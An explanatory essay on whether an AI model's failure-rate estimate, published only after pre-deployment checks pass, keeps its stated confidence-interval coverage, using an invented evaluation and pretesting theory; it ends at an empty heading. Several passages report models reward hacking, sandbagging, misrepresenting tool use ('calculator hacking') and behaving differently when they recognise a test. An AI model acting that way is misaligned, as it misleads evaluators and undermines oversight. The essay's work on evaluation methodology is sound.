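# Reporting an AI model's measured risk only after it passes pre-deployment checks: is the estimate valid, and how conservative is it?

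## What does it mean to report a risk estimate only after checks are passed?

An AI model's risk estimate is the measured rate at which it fails or causes harm on a set of test prompts. Developers use it to stand for the rate in deployment, which they cannot measure before release. This requires assumptions, such as that the test prompts make the model fail about as often as real ones do. Developers can test some of these assumptions statistically, and can make it a rule to report the risk estimate only if the test does not reject the assumption. A test used in this way is a specification check, and an evaluation passes when the check does not reject.

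Economists routinely do the same thing, which statisticians call pretesting. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2024), in *Under the null of valid specification, pre-tests cannot make post-test inference liberal*, describe researchers who compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. The comparison works only if the two groups' outcomes would have moved in parallel without the treatment. So the researchers look for signs of divergence in the years before the treatment began, and many report their result only if they find none.

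### An invented evaluation

Suppose a developer tests one model on two sets of prompts (the developer and all the numbers are invented). The model fails on a share A of the first set, which holds 2,000 test prompts, and on a share B of the second, which holds 500 prompts recorded from real use and replayed to the model. The true failure rate is 2% for both kinds of prompt. The developer doesn't know this, but the example specifies it because counting how often a method gets the rate right requires knowing the true rate.

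A is an estimate, computed from a sample, of a rate nobody can observe directly. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing evaluations, treats every evaluation score as the noisy result of an experiment. If the true rate is 2%, the developer should expect about 40 failures in 2,000 prompts, but could easily get 34 or 47. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. For pass/fail scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of rate × (1 − rate) / number of prompts. For A, that is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 2,000), or 0.31 percentage points. B uses a quarter as many prompts, so its standard error is twice as large, 0.63 points.

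Bias is the error that does not average out over many repetitions. A is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on test prompts. But if the true deployment rate were 3%, A would underestimate it by one percentage point on average, and adding more test prompts would not reduce that bias.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which for A is 0.61 percentage points. If the developer counts 42 failures, A is 2.1% and the interval runs from 1.5% to 2.7%. Someone deciding on a release may only care how high the risk could be. They can use the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, or 2.6% here.

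If people repeatedly compute 95% confidence intervals in valid applications, on average 95% of those intervals will contain the true value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) takes this definition from the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called the coverage. It describes many intervals over the long run, whereas a single interval, such as the one from 1.5% to 2.7%, either contains the true rate or does not.

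One can also measure coverage by simulating data from known true rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this for AI evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 data sets for each rate at several sample sizes, and counted the intervals that contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. These intervals rely on a normal (bell-curve) approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues accept for benchmarks with thousands of questions but consider unreliable below a few hundred. By that standard, the approximation is fine for the 2,000 test prompts but less reliable for the 500 replayed prompts, where about ten failures are expected. The example still treats the approximation as exact, so that any change in coverage comes from the checks and not from small samples.

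It also assumes that the prompts are drawn independently. When questions come in related groups, the standard error can be much larger. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times what it would be if the questions were treated as independent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. The interval around A concerns the second kind of quantity, because it treats the 2,000 prompts as a sample from a larger population of similar prompts. Deployment prompts are a different population, and the standard error doesn't account for any difference between the two. The developer assumes that the failure rate is the same in both.

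### The check

The developer tests this assumption using the difference D = A − B. Because the two samples are independent, the standard error of D is √(0.31² + 0.63²), or 0.70 points. The check passes if D is within 1.96 standard errors of zero, or 1.37 points. The developer reports A and its interval if the check passes, and reports nothing otherwise. With A at 2.1% and B at 2.6%, D is −0.5 points, so the evaluation passes. This check is a simple stand-in for the more varied checks that real developers run.

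A check's level is the probability that it rejects when the assumption is true, here 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects when the assumption is false by a stated amount. Power depends heavily on that amount and on sample size. If the deployment rate were 3% and the test rate 2%, a check with the same 1.37-point cut-off would reject only about one time in three. The other two times, the developer would publish a figure near 2% for a model that fails 3% of the time in deployment.

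So a pass is weak evidence that the true rates are equal. A difference of −0.5 points would be equally unremarkable whether the true rates were the same or a full point apart. Greenland and colleagues note that data which fit one hypothesis will usually fit many others too. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019) say in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?* that a pass can at best rule out the violations that the check would very probably have caught. Here, those violations do not include a one-point gap.

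### What happens to "95%" when the failures disappear

If 1,000 such evaluations are run, each with fresh prompts and a true rate of 2% in both sets, about 950 of the intervals around A will contain 2% and about 50 will miss it. The check rejects about 50 of the 1,000 evaluations, and their results are not published. Conditional coverage is the share of the remaining 950 or so published intervals that contain the true rate.

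Neyman's definition doesn't guarantee that this share is 95%, because he was counting every interval and readers are counting only the published ones. The difference matters because the 950 published evaluations are not a random sample of the 1,000. The evaluations whose intervals miss the true value are those in which chance pushed A far from 2%. Because A is part of D, chance also tends to push D away from zero in those evaluations, which makes them more likely to go unpublished.

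Conditional coverage, the share of published intervals that contain the truth, depends on how many of the 50 misses go unpublished. If all of them do, conditional coverage is 100%. If none do, 50 of the 950 published intervals miss, and it is 94.7%. If missing is unrelated to failing the check, two or three misses go unpublished and it stays at 95%. An interval is conservative, meaning wider than it needs to be, if its coverage is above the stated level, and liberal if its coverage is below that level.

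The counts alone show that a check that rejects so rarely cannot lower the interval's coverage much, as long as the assumption is true. A check that rejected half of all evaluations could lower it more. If it rejected none of the misses, 50 of the 500 published intervals would be wrong and coverage would be 90%.

Greenland and colleagues warn that selective reporting makes the stated meaning of confidence intervals false. They are right that a 95% interval may no longer contain the true value exactly 95% of the time, but their warning leaves open whether it does so more or less often. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille prove that, for a broad class of checks, it does so at least 95% of the time when the assumption holds.

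### Gates and switches

Two other practices look a good deal like a specification check, and what is true of the check need not carry over to them.

A release gate lets a model through if its measured performance is good enough. One simple gate in *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) promotes a new system when its observed pass rate is no more than three points below that of the old one. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, studies gates built from a suite of tests, where a model must pass all of them or some minimum number. Such a gate can clear a model that violates the deployment requirement or reject one that meets it. How often it clears bad models depends on whether the tests tend to be wrong about the same models. In one of Pollanen's examples, ten of 500 candidate models are acceptable, and a model must pass all twelve tests to clear the gate. About 94% of the models that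 clear it are expected to be acceptable if the correlation between the tests' underlying scores is 0.2, and 62% if the correlation is 0.4. These percentages describe the models that clear the gate and do not give the coverage of any interval.

Gates also distort the reported number, which specification checks are not designed to do. This distortion is an instance of the winner's curse, which *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) discusses for experimenters who pick the best-looking of several treatments. The chosen treatment looks good partly because of luck, so its measured result is too favourable on average.

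The same happens with a single model and a threshold. Suppose the developer published A only when it was 2% or lower. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the published figures would average about 1.75%. The 95% upper bound would also be less reliable. It falls below the true rate in 5% of all evaluations, always because A came out very low, so all of these cases would be published. Only about half of all evaluations would be published, so the bound would be too low in about 10% of the published ones (5 in 50) and would hold in about 90%.

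The specification check rejects any D that is too far from zero in either direction, whether A is high or low, so it does not select for favorable results in the same way.

The other practice is switching, in which the analyst reports a different estimate if a check fails. Shamsudheen and Hennig give the example of a psychiatrist comparing a therapy with a placebo. The psychiatrist tests whether the data follow a bell curve, then runs one standard test if they seem to and another if they do not. The study of preliminary tests began with switching, in T. A. Bancroft's *On Biases in Estimation Due to the Use of Preliminary Tests* (1944), which dealt with using a test to decide whether to pool two samples or whether to drop a variable from a regression. Giles (2014) credits Bancroft with starting a literature that had filled two bibliographies by 1988.

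Many of that literature's findings are discouraging. In *On a Preliminary Test for Pooling Mean Squares*, Paull (1950) concluded that a preliminary test at the 5% or 25% level often disturbs the final test enough to lead to wrong inferences. In *Pre-Test Estimation and Testing in Econometrics*, Giles and Giles (1992) explain that this happens because the reported figure is a random mixture of two estimators, and its bias and precision generally match those of neither.

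In the running example, the developer reports A after a pass and B after a failure. The reported figure is therefore B, plus the difference D = A − B whenever the check passes. *A Quick Illustration of Pre-Testing Bias* (Giles, 2016) writes the estimator for a regression in this form. B is right on average, so any bias must come from adding D after a pass. When the true rates are equal, positive and negative values of D cancel. When the test rate is 2% and the deployment rate is 3%, they do not cancel, and the reported figure averages about 2.6%, whereas reporting B every time would average 3%.

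Paull's and Bancroft's results don't apply directly to a developer who reports nothing after a failed check. They concern switching, where every evaluation produces a number, so accuracy is naturally judged over all evaluations. With a specification check, accuracy is judged only over the evaluations that produce a number, because some don't. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille make the same distinction between their setting and research on choosing among models. In practice the difference can be small, since a developer who fails the check, repairs the test set and measures again is in effect using a second estimator.

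If the developer does stay silent, two questions remain. The first is how a pass affects the coverage of the published interval when the failure rates on test and deployment prompts are equal. The second is how far the interval is from the true deployment failure rate when the two rates differ but the check passes anyway.

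## Which checks do AI developers run, and what happens when one fails?

None of the developers discussed below has published a rule that, like the invented developer's, bars reporting a number when a check fails. They check the assumptions behind their measurements, but when they find a problem, they usually correct the number or publish it with a warning. In the few known cases where a number was withheld, the decision was based on someone's judgement, with no stated cut-off.

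OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), written for outside organisations that test AI models, lists five problems that can make a score misleading. The model may earn credit through a shortcut (reward hacking), refuse tasks it could do, have seen the answers before (contamination), or recognise the test and deliberately do badly (sandbagging). Some tasks may also be impossible or wrongly scored. OpenAI wants evaluators to report how they looked for these problems and how confirmed cases changed the score, but it does not ask them to withhold a score. The playbook is meant for tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It leaves open how to evaluate a model's inclination to misbehave, which is closer to what A measures.

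The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has some similar requirements. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. External validity means that results carry over to real-world conditions, which is the assumption the invented developer tests with D. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds that developers must evaluate with high scientific and technical rigour, minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, and include safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Neither paper mentions a numerical pass mark in the Code, or a duty to withhold a risk estimate after a failed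 check.

### Does the test resemble deployment?

In the invented evaluation, B comes from replayed prompts and is assumed to be right on average. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measures how accurate real replays are. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Once the newer model was in use, the same graders assessed its real conversations, so the researchers could compare the forecast with the outcome.

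The error is the larger of the predicted and real rates divided by the smaller. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

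To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The prompts were of the same kind, so any gap between those replies and the real ones had to come from the replay software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors, and without its faults the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers set no error threshold for retracting a forecast. They published the error and wrote that errors of this size limit how much one can rely on the method.

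This comparison needs data from after release. Before release, a developer can check whether the simulation looks real. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, with another model simulating the software tools that Astra would have used. A judge model then saw the real and simulated versions of a task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a perfect simulation. OpenAI states no minimum passing score. It published the resulting misbehaviour rates and cautioned that use inside the company differs from use outside it.

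In their earlier work on coding tasks, Williams and colleagues raised this score from 11.6% to 49.5% by giving the simulator more information, such as the code as it stood at the time. In effect, they repaired the test until it nearly passed, although they also made the judge stricter between rounds.

### Is the score itself right?

Evaluators often use a language model to grade the responses, and that model makes mistakes. The International Network advises them to compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample, but doesn't set a minimum level of agreement. When failures are rare, high agreement can be misleading. Suppose the grader in the invented evaluation caught every real failure but also flagged 1% of acceptable responses. It would agree with careful human graders 99% of the time, but A would average about 3% instead of 2%. The Network also mentions prediction-powered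 inference, which uses the human-labelled sample to correct the estimate instead of making a pass/fail decision.

The Network recommends running each test item several times, because a model's answers vary even at settings meant to remove randomness. This check has no pass mark either, and the variation becomes part of the reported uncertainty.

When a task is broken or a set-up is faulty, developers usually fix the problem and measure again. The Network tells evaluators to document each problem and decide whether it warrants rerunning the affected part. On 22 September 2026, for example, 19 days after releasing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

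Such repairs can introduce their own selection effect. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch bugs, but surprising scores then get more scrutiny than expected ones. Like a release gate, this check depends on the measured result.

To address contamination, OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and testing whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. A model with internet access can also find the answers during the test. In late 2025, NIST described how Scale AI caught models cheating this way. When Scale AI blocked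 the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

### Did the model do the task?

Looking up answers is one form of what NIST calls cheating. Models have also edited the code that scores them and found a software bug's fix in the project's later history. For measurement, NIST considers whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, not whether the model broke a rule or should have known better. If the solution violated that intent, the test may not measure what the evaluator thinks it does. NIST adds that cheating makes comparisons unfair to models that stick to the intended task.

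Evaluators look for cheating by reading transcripts of the model's actions or having another model scan them. When they confirm a case, they can stop counting it as a success, which can change the result a lot. The evaluation organisation METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate, at about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI, whose playbook describes the case, wants readers to see which successes evaluators disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision.

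Refusals, by contrast, can make a score too low, since a model that declines a dangerous task may still be able to do it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used probes to identify refusals and counted them as successes, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. OpenAI calls the result a "conservative upper bound", which here means a deliberately pessimistic score, not a confidence bound with a stated coverage. The commentary suggests that the few large jumps in Astra's scores may be artefacts of this adjustment.

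Anthropic checked its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for refusals and sandbagging, using a procedure quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from several versions of the model and had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, score them. A researcher then reviewed every transcript that showed any sign of sandbagging or scored at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. The review found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. Anthropic concedes, in a passage also quoted there, that such a check could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model did not put into words.

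### Does the model know that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in deployment, so developers search its written reasoning for signs of recognition and report how often they find them. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8% of those by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI reported that Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol across all the tasks (34 against 73). It also reported the comparison using only tasks where neither model had shown signs of recognition, and there Astra had about 57% fewer.

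The International Network recommends reporting test results together with any signs that the model knew it was being tested, and warns that a lack of such signs does not show that the model was unaware. OpenAI published how often such signs appeared in Apollo Research's tests of Astra for deception and sabotage, along with Apollo's judgement of the results. Apollo found signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples at one setting of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. Given those rates and a testing period of three days, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way.

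The closest example of a "report only if passed" decision is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic tested whether the model would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes in three invented scenarios. The model showed many clear signs of recognising all three as tests. Anthropic chose not to publish the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of this kind. The quoted passage includes no rate of test awareness below which Anthropic would have published them.

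Sometimes the evaluator has no usable result to publish. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary, says Apollo could not produce meaningful results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was too aware of being tested, and criticises Anthropic for treating this as a footnote. A developer can also change its overall conclusion. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

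These responses have different statistical consequences. Suppose the invented developer counts 42 failures in 2,000 prompts, but sees signs that the model recognised the test on 100 of them, none of which produced a failure. If the developer drops those 100 prompts, A rises from 2.1% to 2.2% (42 in 1,900) and becomes an estimate of the failure rate on prompts that the model does not recognise as a test. If the developer instead publishes the original figure with a warning, no result is left out, and coverage stays at 95% when the assumptions hold. Selection then occurs only if readers disregard results with warnings.

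### What do reporting standards want fixed in advance?

An evaluator who chooses the checks or cut-offs after seeing the data can nearly always find a combination that gives a pass. The usual protection is preregistration, which means writing down the plan before collecting the data. The International Network regards this as best practice and describes evaluators agreeing on their experiments, and even on draft reports of the results, before they start work with the model. It also tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of test items and report results from another.

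Two proposed reporting standards address this mainly through disclosure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under the checklist, a report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what evidence would falsify its conclusions, and whether the developer preregistered those conditions. As the item is worded, a developer that preregistered nothing could satisfy the last requirement by saying so. McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation.

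*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) reviews 52 papers to determine what should accompany an evaluation. Its framework includes preregistering the design and dealing with contamination, gaming and test awareness before the run. But the public database built on the framework doesn't record commitments made before a run. It leaves them to separate registries because published reports rarely contain evidence of them.

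The database also shows that reporting rarely lets outsiders verify a check. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second measurement to compare it with.

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses and froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the model's release. The data supported the hypothesis that replaying conversations would predict misbehaviour better than difficult prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly (p = 0.047), but not the hypothesis that replaying would predict it better than assuming nothing changes from one model to the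 next (p = 0.66). The researchers published the failed test together with the forecasts.

### A rule with explicit verdicts

The most explicit rule comes from medicine. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria that a system for supporting clinical decisions must meet before deployment. To test one of them, consistency, the evaluator changes how patients' records are encoded without changing their clinical meaning, for example by converting a laboratory value to other units, and measures the share of patients whose yes-or-no decision changes. That share, averaged over all the encoding changes, must be below 5%. The equivalent test for a language model would be to paraphrase the prompts.

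For criteria of this kind, the verdict depends on a 95% interval around the measured value. The system passes if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the limit and fails if the whole interval lies on the other side. If the interval contains the limit, the verdict is "inconclusive" and the evaluator needs a larger test set. A failure calls for an investigation before anyone approves deployment. Running eight tests makes a false positive more likely than running one, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also apply a Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the probability of even one false positive across the eight.

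The invented developer's check lets an evaluation pass when there is too little data to find a problem, whereas the RISED rule requires more data in that case. The developer's check passed with D at −0.5 points. Suppose the developer had instead applied the RISED rule and tolerated a gap of up to one point. The 95% interval for D runs from −1.9 to 0.9, which includes the limit of −1, so the result would have been inconclusive. No value of D could have passed with an interval this wide, because the acceptable range, from −1 to 1, spans only 2 points.

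The limits are still a matter of choice. Bellibatlu and colleagues call theirs starting values and recommend recalibrating them for each use. In one example, the verdict changed from "fail" to "pass" when they raised their limit on changed decisions from 5% to 7.5%. The result also depends on which changes to the records the evaluator tries.

RISED's checks decide whether a model is deployed, not whether its results are published. In a test on 99,492 hospital records of diabetes patients, the model easily passed the encoding check, since only 0.04% of decisions changed when the encoding changed. But accuracy differed too much between groups of patients, and moving the decision threshold reclassified up to 49% of patients. The researchers published all three results. Some of the criteria also measure performance, so this part of RISED is a release gate.

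### Which of these checks have a known error rate?

The statistical results on pretesting concern fixed rules for deciding from data whether a check passes or fails. For such a rule, one can calculate how often it rejects a true assumption. The invented developer's check, RISED's interval rules and the hypotheses that Williams and colleagues preregistered are all of this kind.

A risk calculation may account for only part of the possible error. Williams and colleagues predicted, based on sample size, that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies. OpenAI explains that if a behaviour occurs at a true rate of 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. But the automated audit also has to recognise that case. If it detected only half of such cases, the rate would have to be 0.006% for the same chance of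 detection. The only evidence that the audit can recognise new misbehaviour is a single example, calculator hacking.

Many other checks produce a number without a cut-off, such as the judge's 42.6% or the share of responses that show awareness. A developer could turn them into formal tests, but the conventional 5% level would often be a poor choice. Williams and colleagues asked a model to classify conversations as real use or as a test. It classified 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations as tests, and 5.12% of about 224,000 simulated ones. The two rates are the same for practical purposes, but if the conversations are independent, they differ by about four standard errors, and a check at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that they are equal. The invented check has the opposite weakness, because with only 500 replayed prompts it could miss a difference that matters.

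The remaining checks are informal judgements about whether a solution violated the evaluator's intent, whether a bug warrants a rerun, and whether a model is too aware of the test for its results to be informative. These judgements may well catch problems that no formal test would. But nobody knows how often Anthropic would withhold results like those for Claude Haiku 4.5 if they did represent real behaviour, so the effect of such decisions on the coverage of its published numbers can't be calculated.

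## If the checked assumption is true, is the interval still valid after a pass?

The interval is still valid after a pass if the check is a fixed rule, like the invented developer's, and the samples are large. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille prove that when the assumptions behind an estimate are true, a 95% interval that researchers publish only after a pass contains the true value at least 95% of the time. This holds no matter how strongly the sampling errors of the estimate and the check are correlated.

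In the invented evaluation, that correlation, ρ, is 0.45. It equals the standard error of A divided by that of D (0.31/0.70), because D = A − B and B's error is unrelated to A's. When the assumption holds, the check rejects 50 of every 1,000 evaluations, so 950 intervals are published. About 50 of the 1,000 intervals miss the true rate. The theorem guarantees that the check rejects at least 5% of these, which is two or three, and with ρ at 0.45 it rejects about eight. The other 42 are among the 950 published intervals, so conditional coverage is 95.6%.

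Under the theorem's conditions, a check that rejects half of all evaluations when the assumption is true also rejects at least half of the misses, so the earlier case, in which the check rejected none of them, cannot occur.

### What the theorem requires

When the assumptions hold, the estimate must approach the true value as the sample grows, and its standard error must be correct. The estimate's error and the check statistic must also approach a joint normal distribution, meaning each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. A and D meet this condition because A and B are independent averages over many prompts and D is their difference. Observations can depend on one another, as they do in a time series, so a test set with groups of related prompts isn't ruled out if the standard errors account for the grouping.

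The check statistic has to be centred on zero when the assumption is true. D meets this condition because equal failure rates give an average difference of zero.

The remaining condition is that the results that count as a pass must form a symmetric convex region. The region is symmetric if reversing the sign of any passing result gives another passing result, so D = −1 passes whenever D = 1 does. It is convex if every result between two passing results also passes. For a single statistic, the region is an interval centred on zero, such as the developer's range from −1.37 to 1.37 points.

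When a check uses several statistics, the set of passing results can take more shapes. Suppose the developer compares test and replayed prompts separately for coding and medical questions, then divides each difference by its standard error. One rule requires the sum of the squares of these two standardised differences to stay below a cut-off. The passing results then form a disc on a graph with one standardised difference on each axis. Another rule requires the larger of the two, ignoring signs, to stay below a cut-off, which gives a square. Economists use both kinds of rule to look for diverging trends before a treatment, and both satisfy the condition.

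A developer can also require an evaluation to pass several checks, and doesn't need to adjust for the number of checks. The results that pass all of them lie in the overlap of the individual pass regions, which is symmetric and convex if each region is. Three checks at the 5% level could reject up to 15% of valid evaluations, which would leave more results unpublished but wouldn't reduce coverage among the published ones.

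Some checks compare whole distributions. If a grader scored each response for severity, the developer could compare the distributions of scores on test and replayed prompts using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The theorem also covers such tests, though de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's standard conditions for them require independent observations.

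If the assumption is true, the interval stays valid after a pass even when the check's error rate isn't what the developer thinks it is. Suppose the developer set the cut-off at 1 point, expecting to reject 5% of valid evaluations. The check would reject about 15%, but the published intervals would still have at least 95% coverage. The interval also stays valid if there are kinds of violation that the check couldn't detect even with unlimited data.

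The theorem applies even if the check is useless. Suppose the developer drew two batches of test prompts at random from the same source and compared them with each other. This check would pass about 95% of the time whatever happened in deployment. The guarantee comes from the assumption being true, and the theorem shows only that checking the assumption doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

The whole assumption also has to be true, including any part the check doesn't test. The replayed prompts come from past use. If future users ask for different things, D may still be centred on zero even though the true deployment rate is no longer 2%. In that case, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the interval is valid.

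### How large is large enough?

The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give a number of prompts at which the guarantee begins. Also, even if coverage becomes good for each true failure rate as the sample grows, every sample size might still have some rate for which coverage is poor.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille address this with a uniform version of the theorem, for checks based on a fixed number of statistics. It shows that the lowest coverage across all cases in which the assumption is true is at least 95% in the limit. It requires the normal approximation to hold across all of those cases.

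That requirement is hard to meet for failure rates near zero. If a model fails on one prompt in 2,000, a test with 2,000 prompts will find no failures about 37% of the time. A is then zero, its standard error by the usual formula is also zero, and the interval contains only zero. A developer who measures very rare failures therefore needs a different kind of interval, with or without checks.

### Why evaluations with accurate estimates pass more often

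For one estimate and one check, a short argument proves the result.

If A is exactly 2%, only B's error can move D away from zero, and the check passes about 97% of the time. If A is 2.6%, D is centred on 0.6 points, and the check passes about 89% of the time. If A is 2.9%, which is three standard errors too high, the check passes about 76% of the time. The pass rates are the same when A is too low by the same amounts.

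At an A of 2.6%, the interval around A also stops containing the true rate of 2%. The chance of passing was therefore at least 89% for every evaluation whose interval contains 2%, and at most 89% for every other evaluation. Intervals that contain the true rate are thus more likely to be published than those that miss it, so they make up a larger share of published intervals than of all intervals.

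The argument works for any correlation between A and D. If it were negative, a high A would tend to come with a low D, but a low D is as likely to fail the check as a high one. If it were zero, A's error would not affect the chance of passing, and coverage would stay at exactly 95%. The argument relies on the pass region being an interval centred on zero, because a bell curve has less of its area inside such an interval the further its own centre is from zero.

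### The Gaussian correlation inequality

Checks with several statistics require a more general result, the Gaussian correlation inequality. Royen (2014) proved the full inequality in *A simple proof of the Gaussian correlation conjecture*.

The inequality is easiest to picture on a graph of the developer's single check. Each evaluation is a point, with A's error on the horizontal axis and D on the vertical axis, both in standard errors. A thousand evaluations form a cloud around the origin, and the cloud slopes upward because A and D tend to err in the same direction.

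Let E be the vertical strip between −1.96 and 1.96 on the horizontal axis, which holds the evaluations whose intervals contain the true rate. Let F be the horizontal strip between −1.96 and 1.96 on the vertical axis, which holds the evaluations that pass. The square where the strips cross holds the evaluations that pass and have a correct interval.

Write μ(E) for the share of all evaluations that fall in E over the long run. Here μ(E) and μ(F) are both 95%. If the errors of A and D were independent, the square would hold 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, of the evaluations. The inequality states that correlation can never reduce this share:

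μ(E ∩ F) ≥ μ(E) × μ(F)

The symbol ∩ stands for the overlap of the two regions. In the example, the square holds about 90.8% of the evaluations.

Dividing both sides by μ(F), the probability of passing, gives

μ(E ∩ F) / μ(F) ≥ μ(E)

The left side is conditional coverage, the share of passing evaluations whose intervals are correct, and the right side is the stated coverage. For the developer, conditional coverage is 90.8/95, or 95.6%, and stated coverage is 95%.

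The inequality holds in any number of dimensions and for any two convex regions symmetric about the origin, as long as the cloud is a normal distribution centred on it. F can therefore combine many checks, and E can be a joint confidence region for several failure rates.

Most of the rest of de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's proof extends the result from this idealised cloud to real data. They show that the probability of passing, and the probability of passing with a correct interval, both approach their values under the normal distribution. This convergence could fail if many results landed exactly on the edge of a region, but that has zero probability under a normal distribution. Checks that compare whole distributions involve infinitely many quantities, so the proof approximates them with a finite number, applies the inequality, and then makes the approximation error as small as desired.

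Mathematicians had tried to prove the inequality for decades. Milman (2025) lists the earlier partial results in slides for *Gaussian Correlation via Inverse Brascamp-Lieb*. Khatri and Šidák proved it in 1967 for a symmetric strip and any symmetric convex region. Pitt proved it in 1977 for any two symmetric convex regions in the plane, which inspired the general conjecture.

An interval for one risk estimate is a symmetric strip, so a developer who reports a single failure rate needs only the 1967 result, however many checks there are. Royen's full theorem is needed when one confidence region covers several rates.

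*Quantitative Correlation Inequalities via Semigroup Interpolation* (2020) describes his proof as a gradual change from independence to correlation. The proof starts from a cloud in which the estimate's error and the check statistic are independent, so the overlap holds exactly μ(E) × μ(F). It then introduces the actual correlation little by little and shows that the share in the overlap never falls. In the developer's case, the share rises from 90.25% to 90.8% as ρ goes from 0 to 0.45.

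Royen published the argument for a broader family of distributions than the normal. Latała and Matlak (2015), in *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality*, wrote out the normal case and filled in missing details so that more people could follow it. *Applications of Royen's Gaussian Correlation Inequality in high-dimensional testing* (2026) still describes the result as not very well known among statisticians.

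### What if there is no sharp cut-off?

Many decisions developers make about suspicious results have no stated cut-off. The inequality still has some bearing on these, because it doesn't need the pass region to have a sharp edge. In the paper that goes with the slides, Milman notes that the inequality also holds when functions replace the two regions, provided each function is symmetric about the origin and the points where it exceeds any given level form a convex region.

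The probability of publishing can be such a function. For example, a developer with no rule might ask a reviewer who becomes more likely to object as the gap between A and B grows in either direction. The reviewer almost never objects to a gap of half a point, sometimes objects to a gap of one point, and nearly always objects to a gap of two. If the assumption is true and the reviewer reacts only to the size of the gap, the published intervals still have at least 95% coverage.

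That condition is hard for a human reviewer to meet. A reviewer breaks the symmetry by worrying more about a gap when A is the higher of the two, because a high A makes the model look bad, or by also looking at A itself and being easier to satisfy when it is low. The reviewer's judgement would then work partly as a release gate.

### Does the guarantee extend to upper bounds?

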